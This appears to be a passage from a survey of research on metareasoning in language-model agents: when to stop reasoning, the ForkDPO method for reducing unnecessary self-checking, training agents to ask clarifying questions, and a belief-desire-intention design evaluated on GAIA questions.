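Without a penalty for each attempt, the reasoner should never stop, because another attempt always helps a little. It should stop after six attempts if each one carries a penalty of 2 points. The paper concludes that the reason to stop has to come from something other than the reward for being right. Rewarding only correct answers amounts to calculating the value of computation without subtracting the cost of time.

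*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* trains models by rewarding reasoning only when it improves the answer enough to justify its length. The trained models used roughly 20% to 37% fewer tokens and did about as well. *Learning When to Plan* similarly trains agents in Crafter, a survival game, to decide when to plan. Agents that planned some of the time did better than those that planned at every step or never planned.

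Penalties work less well on long tasks, as Luo, Liu and colleagues found when they tried to train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to stop checking its work excessively. They used a common method in which the model attempts a task several times and learns from the differences in reward. An attempt earned the reward only if it solved the task without any excess checks. After 12 rounds of training, the model checked just as much as before.

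The reason is that an attempt could earn the reward only if it included no unnecessary checks. Suppose the agent has six chances to make an unnecessary check and makes one half the time at each. On average, only one attempt in 64 will avoid them all. There is then an 88% chance that no attempt in a group of eight earns the reward, and if all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. In training, the model learned nothing from 71% of the groups for tasks that didn't specify how much checking to do.

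Luo, Liu and colleagues call these points "silent forks" because every choice there leads to the same outcome, so a reward for success can't distinguish between the choices. Their method, ForkDPO, trains the model directly at these forks. A program replays a successful run, finds the first excess check, and has the model suggest other actions from the same position. Training then teaches the model to prefer the suggestion that does what the task requires and no more. The method also uses forks where the model might skip a required check, so that it doesn't learn to submit as soon as possible.

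On tasks from unfamiliar projects, ForkDPO reduced the share of runs with excess checking from 70.3% to 58.9%, and the median run time from 143 seconds to 90. The same kind of training at randomly chosen points reduced the share only to 67.7%, so choosing the right point matters. Even after ForkDPO, the model still checked too much in most runs. Training can also address the failure to ask needed questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains models to ask the clarifying questions that most help them complete a programming task.

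### Adding explicit intentions

Lawton and colleagues try to give a language model the settled intentions of a belief-desire-intention agent. They argue that language models abandon commitments without explanation and accumulate errors. If each step is 90% reliable, for example, a 30-step task succeeds only about 4% of the time unless something catches the errors.

In their design, the model first extracts the goal and the known facts from a question. It turns the goal into an intention with an explicit completion test, such as whether the program has stored a value under the name "final answer". It then finds a plan in a library or writes a new one, and carries out the steps. After each step, a separate procedure checks the result instead of relying on the model's report of success. If a check fails, the agent makes a new plan. The agent keeps the intention until the intention passes its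 test or the agent has used a fixed number of cycles, which amounts to blind commitment with a time limit.

Deciding when the task is complete is mostly mechanical. Lawton and colleagues report that the program could check about 90% of the conditions for individual steps by matching text, without calling the model again.

They tested the design with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 53 of the easiest GAIA questions. It answered 5 correctly (9.4%) both when it started with no plans and when it started with 52 plans from an earlier run. In that run, it had three attempts at each question and feedback on its wrong answers, and it got 7 right (13.2%).

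The stored plans did improve some of the agent's reasoning. One question was how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. The agent looked up the speed of light when it had no stored plan, but with one it looked up his pace and the distance, and answered 16.95. The scoring program marked this wrong because the expected answer was 17.

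Lawton and colleagues didn't run Qwen3-8B without the added structure, so the scores don't show whether explicit intentions helped. They blame most of the failures on poor web searches and on the agent's tendency to search the web when it should have opened a file. The structure also introduced a new way to stall. If a step stored its result under an unexpected name, later steps kept waiting for a result the agent already had.
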